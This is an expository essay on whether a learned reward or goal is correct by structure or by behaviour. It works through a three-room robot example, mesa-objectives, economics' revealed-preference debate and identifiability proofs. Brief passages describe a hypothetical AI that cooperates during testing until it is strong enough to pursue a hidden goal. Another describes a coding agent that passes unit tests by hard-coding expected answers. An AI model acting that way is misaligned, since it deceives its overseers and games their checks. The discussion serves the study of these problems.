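# Structural identity and behavioural equivalence as standards for a correctly learned objective

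## What a learned objective is and what it could mean to learn it correctly

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards, and someone has to supply the rule that assigns them. For a board game, the rule is short, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. For driving a car or answering a question helpfully, nobody knows how to write the rule down in full, so engineers often have a system learn it from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers an expert's goal from demonstrations. In preference learning, people say which of two behaviours is better, and the system fits a rule to their answers.

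A learned objective is what a trained system has come to aim at. There are two broad standards for judging whether it is the right one. Structural identity requires the learned objective to match the intended one in its reward values, parameters or internal representation. Behavioural equivalence requires only that the two objectives produce the same behaviour over some stated set of situations. A toy example is enough to show how a system can meet the second standard and badly fail the first.

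### A building with three rooms

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. For example, a robot might start in the hall of a small building. If it goes left, it enters a corridor that leads only to room A. If it goes right, it enters a lobby with two doors, the left one to room B and the right one to room C. The trip ends when the robot reaches a room. The hall, corridor, lobby and rooms are the states, and left and right are the actions. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. Here every probability is zero or one, but if the robot's wheels sometimes slipped, some would be in between.

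The reward function gives a number to each step. Say the user most wants the robot in A, would settle for B, and does not want it in C. Then the step into A earns 10, the step into B earns 6, and every other step earns 0. A discount factor, here 0.9, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The return of a trip is the discounted sum

r₀ + 0.9·r₁ + 0.9²·r₂ + …

so a trip to A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, a trip to B is worth 5.4, and a trip to C is worth nothing.

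A policy gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. When the robot starts in the hall, any policy that goes left is optimal. Regret is the true return the robot loses by not following an optimal policy. It is 3.6 for going to B and 9 for going to C.

Now suppose the robot learns the user's preferences slightly wrong. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot learns the ranking A, C, B. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives these rankings; the floor plan and numbers are added here for illustration. Let the learned reward be 10 for A, 6 for C and 0 for B. A robot that maximises it goes left, reaches A and has zero regret. Even a thousand trips from the hall would not reveal the error. If someone then locks the corridor, the robot goes right twice and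 ends up in C, the room the user likes least, when it could have obtained 5.4.

### Where the objective sits

Before we can compare the robot's objective with the user's, we have to say where the robot's objective is. There are three candidates, and "structural" and "behavioural" mean something different for each.

The most convenient form of learned objective is a reward model, a reward function learned from data and kept separate from the system that acts, usually as a neural network. Anyone can give it a step and see the reward it assigns. Structural identity means that these rewards match the user's. Behavioural equivalence means that a policy trained on the reward model acts like one trained on the true reward. The common check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This method can pass an incorrect reward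 model, such as the A, C, B reward, and can fail a perfect one if the training algorithm optimises it poorly.

Often there is only a policy and no separate reward model, so the objective is whatever an observer attributes to the policy based on its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this the behavioural objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, and notes that even a bottle cap arguably has one by this definition. Behavioural equivalence is easy to state here because it compares actions directly. Structural identity is harder to state because it can only mean that the reward function inferred from the actions has the right values, but the robot's trips to A fit both rankings equally well.

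The third place is inside the network. The same work distinguishes the mesa-objective, which is the objective a trained network actively uses if it runs its own optimisation process. The network's internal workings determine this objective, whatever an observer might infer from outside. Structural identity here concerns what the network represents and computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes a corresponding distinction between methods. Behavioural study uses input–output pairs from a finite test set, while mechanistic study examines the network's parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers can apply both to the same system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through a grid with the optimal policy,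 then tried to decode the goal's location and the planned moves from the model's activations.

### Grades of agreement

The options are clearest for a reward model. From strict to loose, they run as follows.

| Grade | What must agree | Does the A, C, B reward pass while A is open? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical values | The number for every step | No |
| Identical up to harmless transformations | The numbers, after allowing for changes that never affect which policies are best | No |
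| Same policy ordering | The ranking of all policies by expected return | No: the trips to B and C swap places |
| Same optimal policies | The top of that ranking | Yes, for a robot that starts in the hall |
| Same actions on tested states | What the robot does where someone has watched it | Yes |

Ties aside, each grade implies the ones below it.

Almost no one needs a learned reward to have exactly the same values as the true one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the difference between rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) to a choice of units, like dollars or cents. Potential shaping is also harmless. It gives each state a score, then adds to each step's reward the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement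 Learning* (2026) explains that this shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

At this second grade, the two standards nearly coincide. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in *every* environment with the same states. For rewards attached to states, they prove that this holds exactly when the two functions differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Behaviour across all possible environments would therefore determine the reward's structure about as well as anyone could want, but nobody tests in all possible environments.

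Which transformations are harmless also depends on how the reward is used. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) dismisses the ambiguity that remains within an equivalence class as "merely representational and of no real consequence", but in its setting the only harmless change is a constant shift. The agent maximises the sum of the unknown reward and a separate reward for the task at hand, so doubling the unknown reward would change their relative weight.

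*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that requiring two rewards to order all policies the same way is strictly stronger than requiring them to have the same optimal policies. It also requires more than ranking the rooms correctly. Suppose the learned reward is 10 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, which puts the rooms in the right order but gives B far too little. If a fault in the building makes the corridor lead to A half the time and to C the other half, going left from the hall is worth 4.5 under the true reward and a sure trip to B is worth 5.4. Under the learned reward the trip to B is worth only 0.9, so the robot goes left.

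Whether two rewards have the same optimal policies depends on how "optimal" is defined. Gleave and colleagues count a policy as optimal if it maximises expected return from the starting states, and the A, C, B reward meets the standard under this definition. Skalse and Abate require the best action in every state, including states that the policy never enters. The A, C, B reward then fails, because the best door to choose in the lobby is different under the two rewards.

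Many different rewards meet the loosest grade. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that observing an optimal policy leaves the reward effectively unconstrained in states the policy does not visit, as long as the reward never makes going there attractive. In the building, the learned rewards for B and C could be any numbers below 10 and the robot would still walk to A.

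A grade must also specify the range of environments it applies to. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. If the set consists of the building with the corridor open and the building with it locked, the reward of 10, 1 and 0 meets this standard despite its faults, but the A, C, B reward does not.

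None of these grades concerns how a network computes its outputs. Two reward models could both output 10, 6 and 0 for the three rooms, one by looking up the room's name in a list and the other by responding to the colour of the door. They would agree at the strictest grade on every step in the building, even though they compute different things. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesises that trained networks often contain several separate mechanisms for one function where a single reusable one would be better. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise describes tidy internal organisation as rare among the representations that solve a given problem.

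Having the same internal computation is thus a separate requirement, and it is hard to state. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different subnetworks replicated one model's behaviour and several different algorithms passed causal tests of fit to the same network. If that holds generally, "the computation inside the network" may not refer to a single thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes avoiding part of this difficulty by testing whether two models implement the same algorithm without first specifying the algorithm.

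A matching representation of the goal does not guarantee matching behaviour either. A network could represent the user's ranking exactly but plan badly and end up in C. Arghal and colleagues similarly note that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability and may be weak evidence about whether the agent has the goal.

### How the situation can change

Locking the corridor changes the dynamics, because going left no longer leads to A, though the rooms and the starting point stay the same. Milder changes can cause the same failure. Lengthening the corridor until A lies seven steps from the hall reduces the value of the trip there to about 5.3, just under the 5.4 for B. Under the true reward the robot should now go to B, but under the learned one it goes to C. Amin and Singh use this kind of change as a test. In their gridworld an agent always walks to a square x, and nobody can tell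 whether another square, y, also carries some reward. Rearranging the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four reveals the reward at y, because the agent then goes there.

Even if the building stays the same, a robot that starts in the lobby walks into C, with a regret of 6. The robot can also end up in the lobby by mistake. If it turns the wrong way in the hall one time in ten, it loses 0.54 per trip on average compared with a robot that has the same error rate but the right reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, since real training algorithms may not find an optimal policy, it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering.

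Comparing the learned and true rewards for the steps into B and C would have revealed the error before either failure occurred, although watching trips from the hall could not have.

The problem is worse for a wholly novel state, such as a new room D that neither training nor testing covered. The reward model still outputs a number for D, but the model with the list of names and the model that responds to door colours may disagree there, even though they agree everywhere else. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states are very different. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it favours when the data leave the choice open. The user may not have a view about D either, and then there is no true value for the learned one to match.

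Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal account that fits the first two kinds of change. They treat a distribution shift as an intervention that gives some variables in a causal model new probabilities, as when a system trained on weather reports from a cool country receives reports from a hot one. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays capable under new distributions but pursues a different objective and performs very badly on the intended one. The robot in room C fits this description because it wasted no steps getting there. Room D fits the formal account less easily, because an intervention changes the probabilities of variables that the model already contains.

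### Success for what purpose

Whether the A, C, B reward is good enough depends on its use. It is good enough for a robot that always starts in the hall, never takes a wrong turn and works in a building whose corridor never changes. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. An application tolerates the ambiguity in a source of data if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that application. Skalse and Abate write that inverse reinforcement learning needs to recover a demonstrator's real preferences if the aim is to learn what that person values, but not if the aim is only to imitate them, provided that the inferred preferences help with the imitation.

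Reusing a learned reward in a second environment requires more than good behaviour in the original one, and how much more can depend on where the reward was learned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Teaching in the first recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. A developer who sees good behaviour in one environment therefore still has to decide which grade of agreement should count as success, and for what purpose.

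## Arguments for judging a goal by behaviour or by internal structure

A developer has to know what the learned objective is before choosing a grade of agreement. If there is only a trained network and no separate reward model, people disagree about whether the goal lies in the system's behaviour or in something inside the system that produces it. Suppose two robots in the building with three rooms always make the same turns. One searches through possible routes and picks whichever ends in the best room. The other looks up the correct turn in a huge table that covers every floor plan and starting point. Do they have the same goal?

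### If all behaviour were known

On the behavioural view, two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation have the same goal. People ask about an AI system's goals because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful, and that depends on what it does. Attributing different goals to the two systems would not help answer that question. Internal structure matters on this view only as evidence of behaviour, though the code or weights may be the best evidence of how a system would act in situations nobody has observed.

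The behavioural view draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that his account treats intentions as a level of explanation for systems too complex to explain physically. Several such explanations can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context.

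The argument from safety is incomplete, because even if safety depends only on behaviour, a goal could be one of the causes of behaviour, and then there is no reason to define it by its effects. For example, we care whether people are angry partly because angry people are more likely to hit us, but someone can be angry and walk away, or can fake anger while feeling none. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that if fake anger and real anger led to the same behaviour in every situation, knowing which one someone had would not help us predict whether they will hit us. That seems right, but only if the behaviour would be the same in literally every situation.

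If ten doors in the building can each be locked or open, the second robot's table needs 1,024 floor plans. With 300 doors, it needs more floor plans than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real robot that coped with all of them would have to work out its turns, probably much as the first robot does. So a case in which two robots behave identically everywhere but differ completely inside may be too unrealistic for us to learn much from it about the concept of a goal.

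For systems we can build, knowing the internals clearly helps to predict behaviour. AlphaGo, the Go program, searches through possible continuations of a game, but one of its components, a network that evaluates positions, plays well even without the search. It would be hard to tell from a few games which of the two was playing, but knowing would help to predict moves in new positions. A behaviourist can accept this, because the internals are being used to predict behaviour. Both sides would therefore examine the internals, though they disagree about whether internal structure or behaviour defines the goal.

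The disagreement is more serious when it concerns people. A learned objective is supposed to match what somebody wants, so an account of goals has to cover the user as well as the robot. The robot is there to serve the user's wants, so they matter for more than predicting what the user will do. It is also much less obvious for a person than for a robot that wants are nothing more than facts about what they would do.

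A weaker version of the behavioural view withstands these objections. On this version, goals need not be defined by behaviour, but any useful account of them must specify the range of behaviour a goal leads to, such as whether a system with that goal will resist correction. Even a structural definition must do this, since otherwise we could find the structure and learn nothing about risk. It is still unclear whether anyone can describe that range precisely.

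### The objective in use and the apparent objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The robot that searches through routes is an optimiser and so has a mesa-objective. The robot with the table has only a behavioural objective, which is easy to assign to any system. The bottle cap's behavioural objective could be a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, which does not help predict what it will do.

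The distinction is meant to help with distribution shift. In the work's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards throughout training. The two goals diverge when the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If the agent is an optimiser, its mesa-objective should predict where it goes better than the training reward does, because the agent computes its actions from that objective and no longer uses the reward. A capable optimiser might also behave as intended because doing so serves some other goal, so Arghal and colleagues regard good behaviour as weaker evidence of alignment in more capable systems.

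One objection is that the behavioural objective depends on "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning, which has no definition. Suppose the robot in the hall turns right one time in ten. A perfect method would have to distinguish a slip from a mild preference for the rooms on the right. It would also need a list of the actions the robot could have taken and a rule for choosing among rewards that fit its behaviour equally well. Proofs show that there are usually many such rewards. Until these questions are settled, "the behavioural objective" doesn't refer to a single objective.

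A more radical objection is that the distinction doesn't help predict behaviour. A tree grows as if to maximise the sunlight on its leaves, and that description predicts its growth whether or not anything in the tree runs a search. Similarly, a network that has learned to estimate the value of each move in a video game, and always picks the highest, acts as if it wants a high score. That description may still predict its behaviour in new levels if its estimates remain accurate. A mesa-objective, on the other hand, may fail to predict behaviour in new settings. An agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings can keep the same objective and still act in ways that don't serve it, because the model is wrong about places it has never seen.

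The best reply in favour of internal structure is that knowing the mechanism at least lets us predict the kind of failure. If an agent plans with a learned map, we can expect its behaviour to diverge from its objective where the map is wrong. If we have observed only that it acts as if it wants a high score, we cannot predict when it will stop doing so. This is a good reason to look inside the agent, but a behaviourist can accept it too, because it concerns prediction.

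Deception also doesn't decide between the two standards. A system whose goal is to make paperclips might cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Its behaviour during testing would suggest a harmless goal, but its behaviour over its whole life would fit the goal of making paperclips. A behavioural standard can account for this deception by distinguishing behaviour so far from all behaviour, without referring to internal structure.

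### Which situations count

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* splits alignment into intent alignment, roughly having the right aim, and capability robustness, pursuing one's behavioural objective well even in unfamiliar situations. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* objects that we infer the behavioural objective from what a system accomplishes, which makes "intent" hard to tell apart from impact. It suggests using the mesa-objective instead. A system would then have the right intent if the best policy for its mesa-objective would be good for humans, and it would have "inner robustness" if its strategies for achieving that objective generalised well. The choice of objective affects how we diagnose failures. If the maze agent ignores a blue door, it has failed at its own goal only if that goal was doors rather than red things.

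We could define an agent's behavioural objective as one that fits its behaviour in the situations tested so far, and its mesa-objective as any objective that fits its behaviour in all possible environments. Amin and Singh showed that behaviour across all environments determines a reward up to scale and a constant, so the mesa-objective would be nearly unique under this definition.

But this can't be right as an account of what goes on inside an agent, because agents can fail to act on their own goals. People who want to be happy often do things that make them miserable. It seems better to define the behavioural objective over the full range of environments, as "perfect" suggests, and to allow that the mesa-objective may differ even from that. Amin and Singh's proof rules out such a difference by assuming that the agent acts optimally.

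A robot can pass a structural test of its objective but fail a behavioural one. Suppose a robot stores exactly the user's values for rooms A, B and C, but its map always swaps the labels of B and C. Whatever the floor plan, it acts just like a robot with a correct map and a reward that swaps the values of B and C. Rearranging the building therefore wouldn't show that the robot's beliefs are wrong and its objective is right.

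If someone corrected the map, the robot would start going to B. But receiving a correction is another situation, so if the two robots respond to it differently, they weren't behaviourally equivalent. Both sides could then agree that someone had tested too few kinds of situation. The difference is purely internal only if no correction could ever reach the robot, and in that case the two sides disagree about what a goal is.

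Appealing to every possible environment has other problems. The proof assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and the same in every environment. It also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its surroundings, so that one can move the same agent between environments. With real systems, it may be unclear where to draw that boundary. Testing a limited family of changes is more practical, but the change that matters may lie outside the family.

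The structural standard is also difficult to apply because a network may have no mesa-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that a learned algorithm need not be an optimiser. A network could contain a mixture of conflicting rules of thumb, with no single objective to compare with the user's. A behavioural requirement, such as acting acceptably on every reasonably likely input, still makes sense for such a network.

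### The same dispute in economics

Economists have argued about this for much longer, with "preference" in place of "goal". In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson wrote that once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, it lost its only value as a non-circular explanation of behaviour. For example, if our only reason to think that coffee gives Anna more utility than tea is that she buys coffee, her utility can't explain why she buys it. Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". In the theory of revealed preference, which grew out of this work, someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first.

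Samuelson may not have been much of a behaviourist. *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his work from 1936 to 1940, argues that by about mid-1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. But his circularity argument doesn't depend on his later views, and it applies directly to goals that an observer attributes to a policy.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that revealed-preference theorists tend to conflate. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists may use, and the second is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. The first doesn't imply the second. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List reject both claims, and they think the second is much harder to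 defend.

Their positive argument is that science provisionally accepts the existence of whatever its best theories require, such as electrons, and that the best theories of economic decisions require preferences and beliefs. This is less convincing for trained networks, because the argument applies to a given network only if the best theory of that network attributes goals to it, and for many networks nobody knows yet whether the best theory will.

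The most useful example comes from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since the guest picks medium over small and then small over medium. Perhaps the guest follows a rule against taking the biggest, wants the host's approval, or has complicated preferences about apples in particular company. All three explanations fit these choices but could lead to different ones elsewhere. A guest who only wanted approval might take the large apple once the host left the room.

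Dietrich and List point out that only some of the rival explanations may let us predict choices in situations nobody has observed. This is probably the strongest argument for mentalism that AI developers can use, though again a behaviourist could accept most of it. Dietrich and List also regard preferences as higher-level states identified by the role they play, not as brain processes. By that standard, two networks could have the same goal without sharing any parameters.

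Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, finds a problem with identifying preferences by their role. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing Aerosmith and 80 for hearing Beyoncé, and she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. So she ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the first gamble, then the reverse gamble, then Beyoncé for certain.

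Clarke shows that saying Eve's circumstances cause her utilities and probabilities, and that these cause her choices, may add almost nothing to a list of which circumstances lead to which choices. We can gather all the brain states that result from the circumstances in which her utility for Aerosmith is supposed to be 100, and call that collection "a utility of 100". Any correct list of choices will then yield utilities of a sort. To avoid this, one must restrict what counts as a genuine internal variable, and the restrictions introduce risky claims about the brain.

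The same trick would work on a neural network, so anyone who claims to have found the network's objective inside it needs to show more than a match between some set of internal states and its choices. Clarke's proof concerns variables that only link circumstances to choices, so it would help to show that the supposed objective also affects something else, such as the network's answers to questions about its plans. Clarke thinks the argument among economists is mainly about method (which explanations to seek and what evidence to use) and only secondarily about what exists.

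### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal structure provides an objective measure of goals. On the behavioural side, they mainly criticise a definition from MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a grid that may or may not want cheese. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues assign a score of zero in such cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviour then gets the same score.

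That objection is weak. A grid without cheese is a poor test of whether a mouse wants cheese, and a score of zero for everyone reflects this. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such technical problems would be easy to address. They also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent can do and then how fully it uses those abilities, which helps to distinguish not wanting the cheese from being unable to reach it.

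Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. One can always add another condition to the description, and it is generally hard to tell whether the goal includes it. An experiment can distinguish any two descriptions that predict different actions, as blue doors do for the maze agent, but no finite set of experiments will distinguish them all. They also show that when two mice compete and each has to guess what the other will do, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goals hard to measure in such settings, but it doesn't make them subjective.

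They argue against judging a goal by internal structure because very different mechanisms can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no representation of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear versions of this classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, and that for most problems most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

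This conclusion is far too strong for the experiment. A network's weights determine everything it does with an input, so if the two groups of networks sort data differently, the difference must be in the weights. The classifiers failed to find it, perhaps because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure could come from the classifiers they chose. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of having a goal, and reading raw weights is only one way to examine a network's internal structure. Arghal and colleagues, for example, used activations.

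Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining point is that a measurement of goals shows how well a chosen model fits a system. This is true, but the measurement can still be objective. Speed depends on a frame of reference, yet people who use the same frame get the same speed. Similarly, once an investigator has fixed the candidate goals, the environments and the assumptions about competence, whether "doors" predicts the agent's moves better than "red things" is a matter of fact. Their point rules out only a single answer that holds under every choice of model. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. They note that the way people use these agents keeps changing, so today's simulations may not stay relevant.

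Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic about behaviour, provided that testers look beyond success rates. Two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Two coding agents can pass all the unit tests, one by fixing the fault and the other by writing in the expected answers for the cases that failed. They say that success alone fails to identify a property if two policies can have the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test is a further measurement of the agent's actions that differs whenever the property does. For a coding agent, one might measure how large and how specific its edits are. For a robot that always reaches room A, one could lock the corridor and see what it does.

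This is a clear statement of what a test should achieve, but it gives developers no method for finding one. To know that a test separates all agents that differ in some property, a developer would already need another way to recognise that property. Cherep and colleagues see interpretability, the study of models' internals, as a complement to behavioural tests that can be used to investigate how a network produces a pattern those tests have found. They also argue that the process behind an agent's success is often the best guide to what the agent will do after a distribution shift, which is close to the structuralists' reason for examining internals.

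Their definition is also limited because a behavioural test depends only on what agents do, so it must give the same result for any two agents that act alike everywhere. If the robot with the swapped labels can never learn that its map is wrong, no behavioural test can distinguish it from a robot that wants the A, C, B ranking. The difference doesn't matter for predicting where the robot will go, but an engineer repairing it has to know whether to change the map or the reward.

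## Proofs about what observed behaviour leaves undetermined

An engineer often cannot tell from a robot's behaviour alone whether it has a bad map or a bad reward. Proofs show exactly how much else behaviour leaves undetermined. Most of them assume the learner has unlimited data, so the remaining uncertainty cannot come from too few observations. A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data only narrow it down to a set of candidates. These candidates explain the observed behaviour equally well but can lead to different actions once the environment changes.

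### Three changes that preserve the ranking of policies

To see why potential shaping is harmless, write Φ(s) for the score it gives to state s, which is zero where the trip ends. If the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. On a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

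[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every trip from the same starting state therefore changes in value by the same amount.

For example, suppose the corridor in the building with three rooms has a score of 5 and every other state has a score of 0. The step into the corridor now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from there into room A earns 10 − 5 = 5. The whole trip is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. No robot would act differently under the new numbers, though someone reading them might think the user likes corridors.

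The cancellation happens on every trip, whatever the probabilities of the steps. This is why Ng, Harada and Russell could prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policies under all transition dynamics. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves them under all dynamics, because it multiplies every return by that number.

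A third change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution after the symbol for the next state, leaves behaviour unchanged only under particular dynamics. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to x or y with equal chance, a reward of 1 for each outcome can become 2 for x and 0 for y. S′-redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible step to any number.

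Skalse and Abate prove that, if the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank policies in the same order in an environment exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

The three changes clearly preserve the ordering, and a counting argument shows roughly why no others do. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 of these frequencies. They must satisfy 100 conditions, one per state, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there. Policies can therefore differ in 300 independent directions. The ordering fixes the reward in those directions, up to scale, and the other 100 directions correspond to the 100 scores that can be chosen freely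 in shaping.

### When the odds change

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky action, which leads to x or y, and an alternative with a certain reward of 0.5. The first reward function assigns 1 to both x and y, while the second assigns 2 to x and 0 to y. The risky action has an expected value of 1 under both, so both functions rank it above the alternative, and they rank all policies in the same order.

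If y becomes 90 per cent likely, the risky action is still worth 1 under the first reward but only 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 under the second, so an agent that learned the second switches to the rival. If the first reward is the true one, that agent loses half of what it could have had. Comparing the two rewards for reaching x would have revealed the problem, but no test of behaviour under the old odds could have, even one that ranked all possible policies.

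In this example the chance of y has to pass 75 per cent before the choice flips. But a reward of 31 for x and −29 for y also averages 1 under the old odds. With that reward, if the chance of y rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the risky action is worth 0.49 × 31 − 0.51 × 29 = 0.4, and the choice flips to the rival. So any shift, however small, can flip the choice under some reward that fits the data.

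Skalse and colleagues prove that if data determine a reward only up to S′-redistribution, the expected reward of an action is undetermined wherever the dynamics change. If the dynamics change for every action in every state, any policy could look optimal. Skalse and Abate add that, however slight the change in dynamics, any given set of data is compatible with some rewards that are as far apart as their distance measure allows.

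These are worst-case results, and a learner would need an odd reason to infer 31 and −29 when 1 and 1 fit equally well. If it assumes that no reward in the example is larger than 2 in absolute value, the chance of y again has to pass 75 per cent before anything goes wrong. That protection comes from the assumption, since the behaviour is the same either way.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem with shaping, because the shaping terms cancel only if the agent uses the same γ as the shaping formula. If the lobby has a score of 1,000 and γ = 0.9, the step into the lobby earns 900 and the step from there into room B earns 6 − 1,000 = −994. The trip is worth 900 − 0.9 × 994 = 5.4, the same as without shaping. If the rewards stay the same but the agent uses γ = 0.89, the trip to B is worth 15.3 and the trip to A is worth 8.9, so the robot now prefers B. Skalse and Abate prove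 that no data source that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee the right optimal policies under a different discount factor, except where actions don't affect what happens next.

Many algorithms let rewards depend only on the state and the action. This rules out redistribution, since each action has only one reward, but shaping is no longer harmless. For example, with scores of 5.85 for the hall, 10 for the corridor and 3 for the lobby, the shaped reward is 3.15 for going left in the hall, −3.15 for going right, 0 for the step into A, 3 for the step into B and −3 for the step into C. In the original building, this is equivalent to the true reward.

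Suppose someone then swaps the hall's two exits. If the numbers are attached to steps, the 3.15 stays with the step into the corridor, and the robot correctly goes right. If they are attached to actions, going left still gets 3.15 even though it now leads to the lobby. So the robot goes left, ends in B, and loses 3.6, although it could have reached A.

### Which data leave less open

Some kinds of data rule out more rewards than others. Skalse and colleagues compare them by which rewards each kind cannot distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. One kind of data is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that the first cannot distinguish, the second cannot distinguish either. The same comparison shows which kinds of data are sufficient for a given use of the reward, such as computing optimal policies.

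| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of trips and parts of trips, with random errors of a known form | Rewards for impossible steps |
| The same comparisons without errors | Also the scale, and in some environments how far apart the rewards are |
| The full policy of an expert who makes random errors of a known form | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
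| Every optimal action in every state | Also the scale, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Trips by an optimal expert | Also most of what happens in states the expert never enters |

Mistakes in comparing trips can help identify a person's rewards. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, the odds of someone preferring one trip to another are e raised to β times the difference in the trips' returns, where β measures how reliable the person is. The frequency of mistakes then reveals the size of the difference, whereas a person who never makes mistakes reveals only which trip is better. In the faulty building, where the corridor leads to A or C with equal chance, such a person would give the same answer to every comparison of trips or parts of trips whether the rewards were 10, 6 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, even though the better turn in the hall differs between the two cases.

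The same holds for demonstrations. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value. If β is 1, the expert turns right in the hall about once in 38 trips, since the trip to A is worth 3.6 more than the trip to B. In the lobby, the expert chooses B over C with odds of about 400 to 1. Under the A, C, B reward these odds would be reversed, so enough trips would reveal the error, whereas a perfect expert's trips would not. Data from a Boltzmann-rational expert determine the whole policy ordering, provided the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

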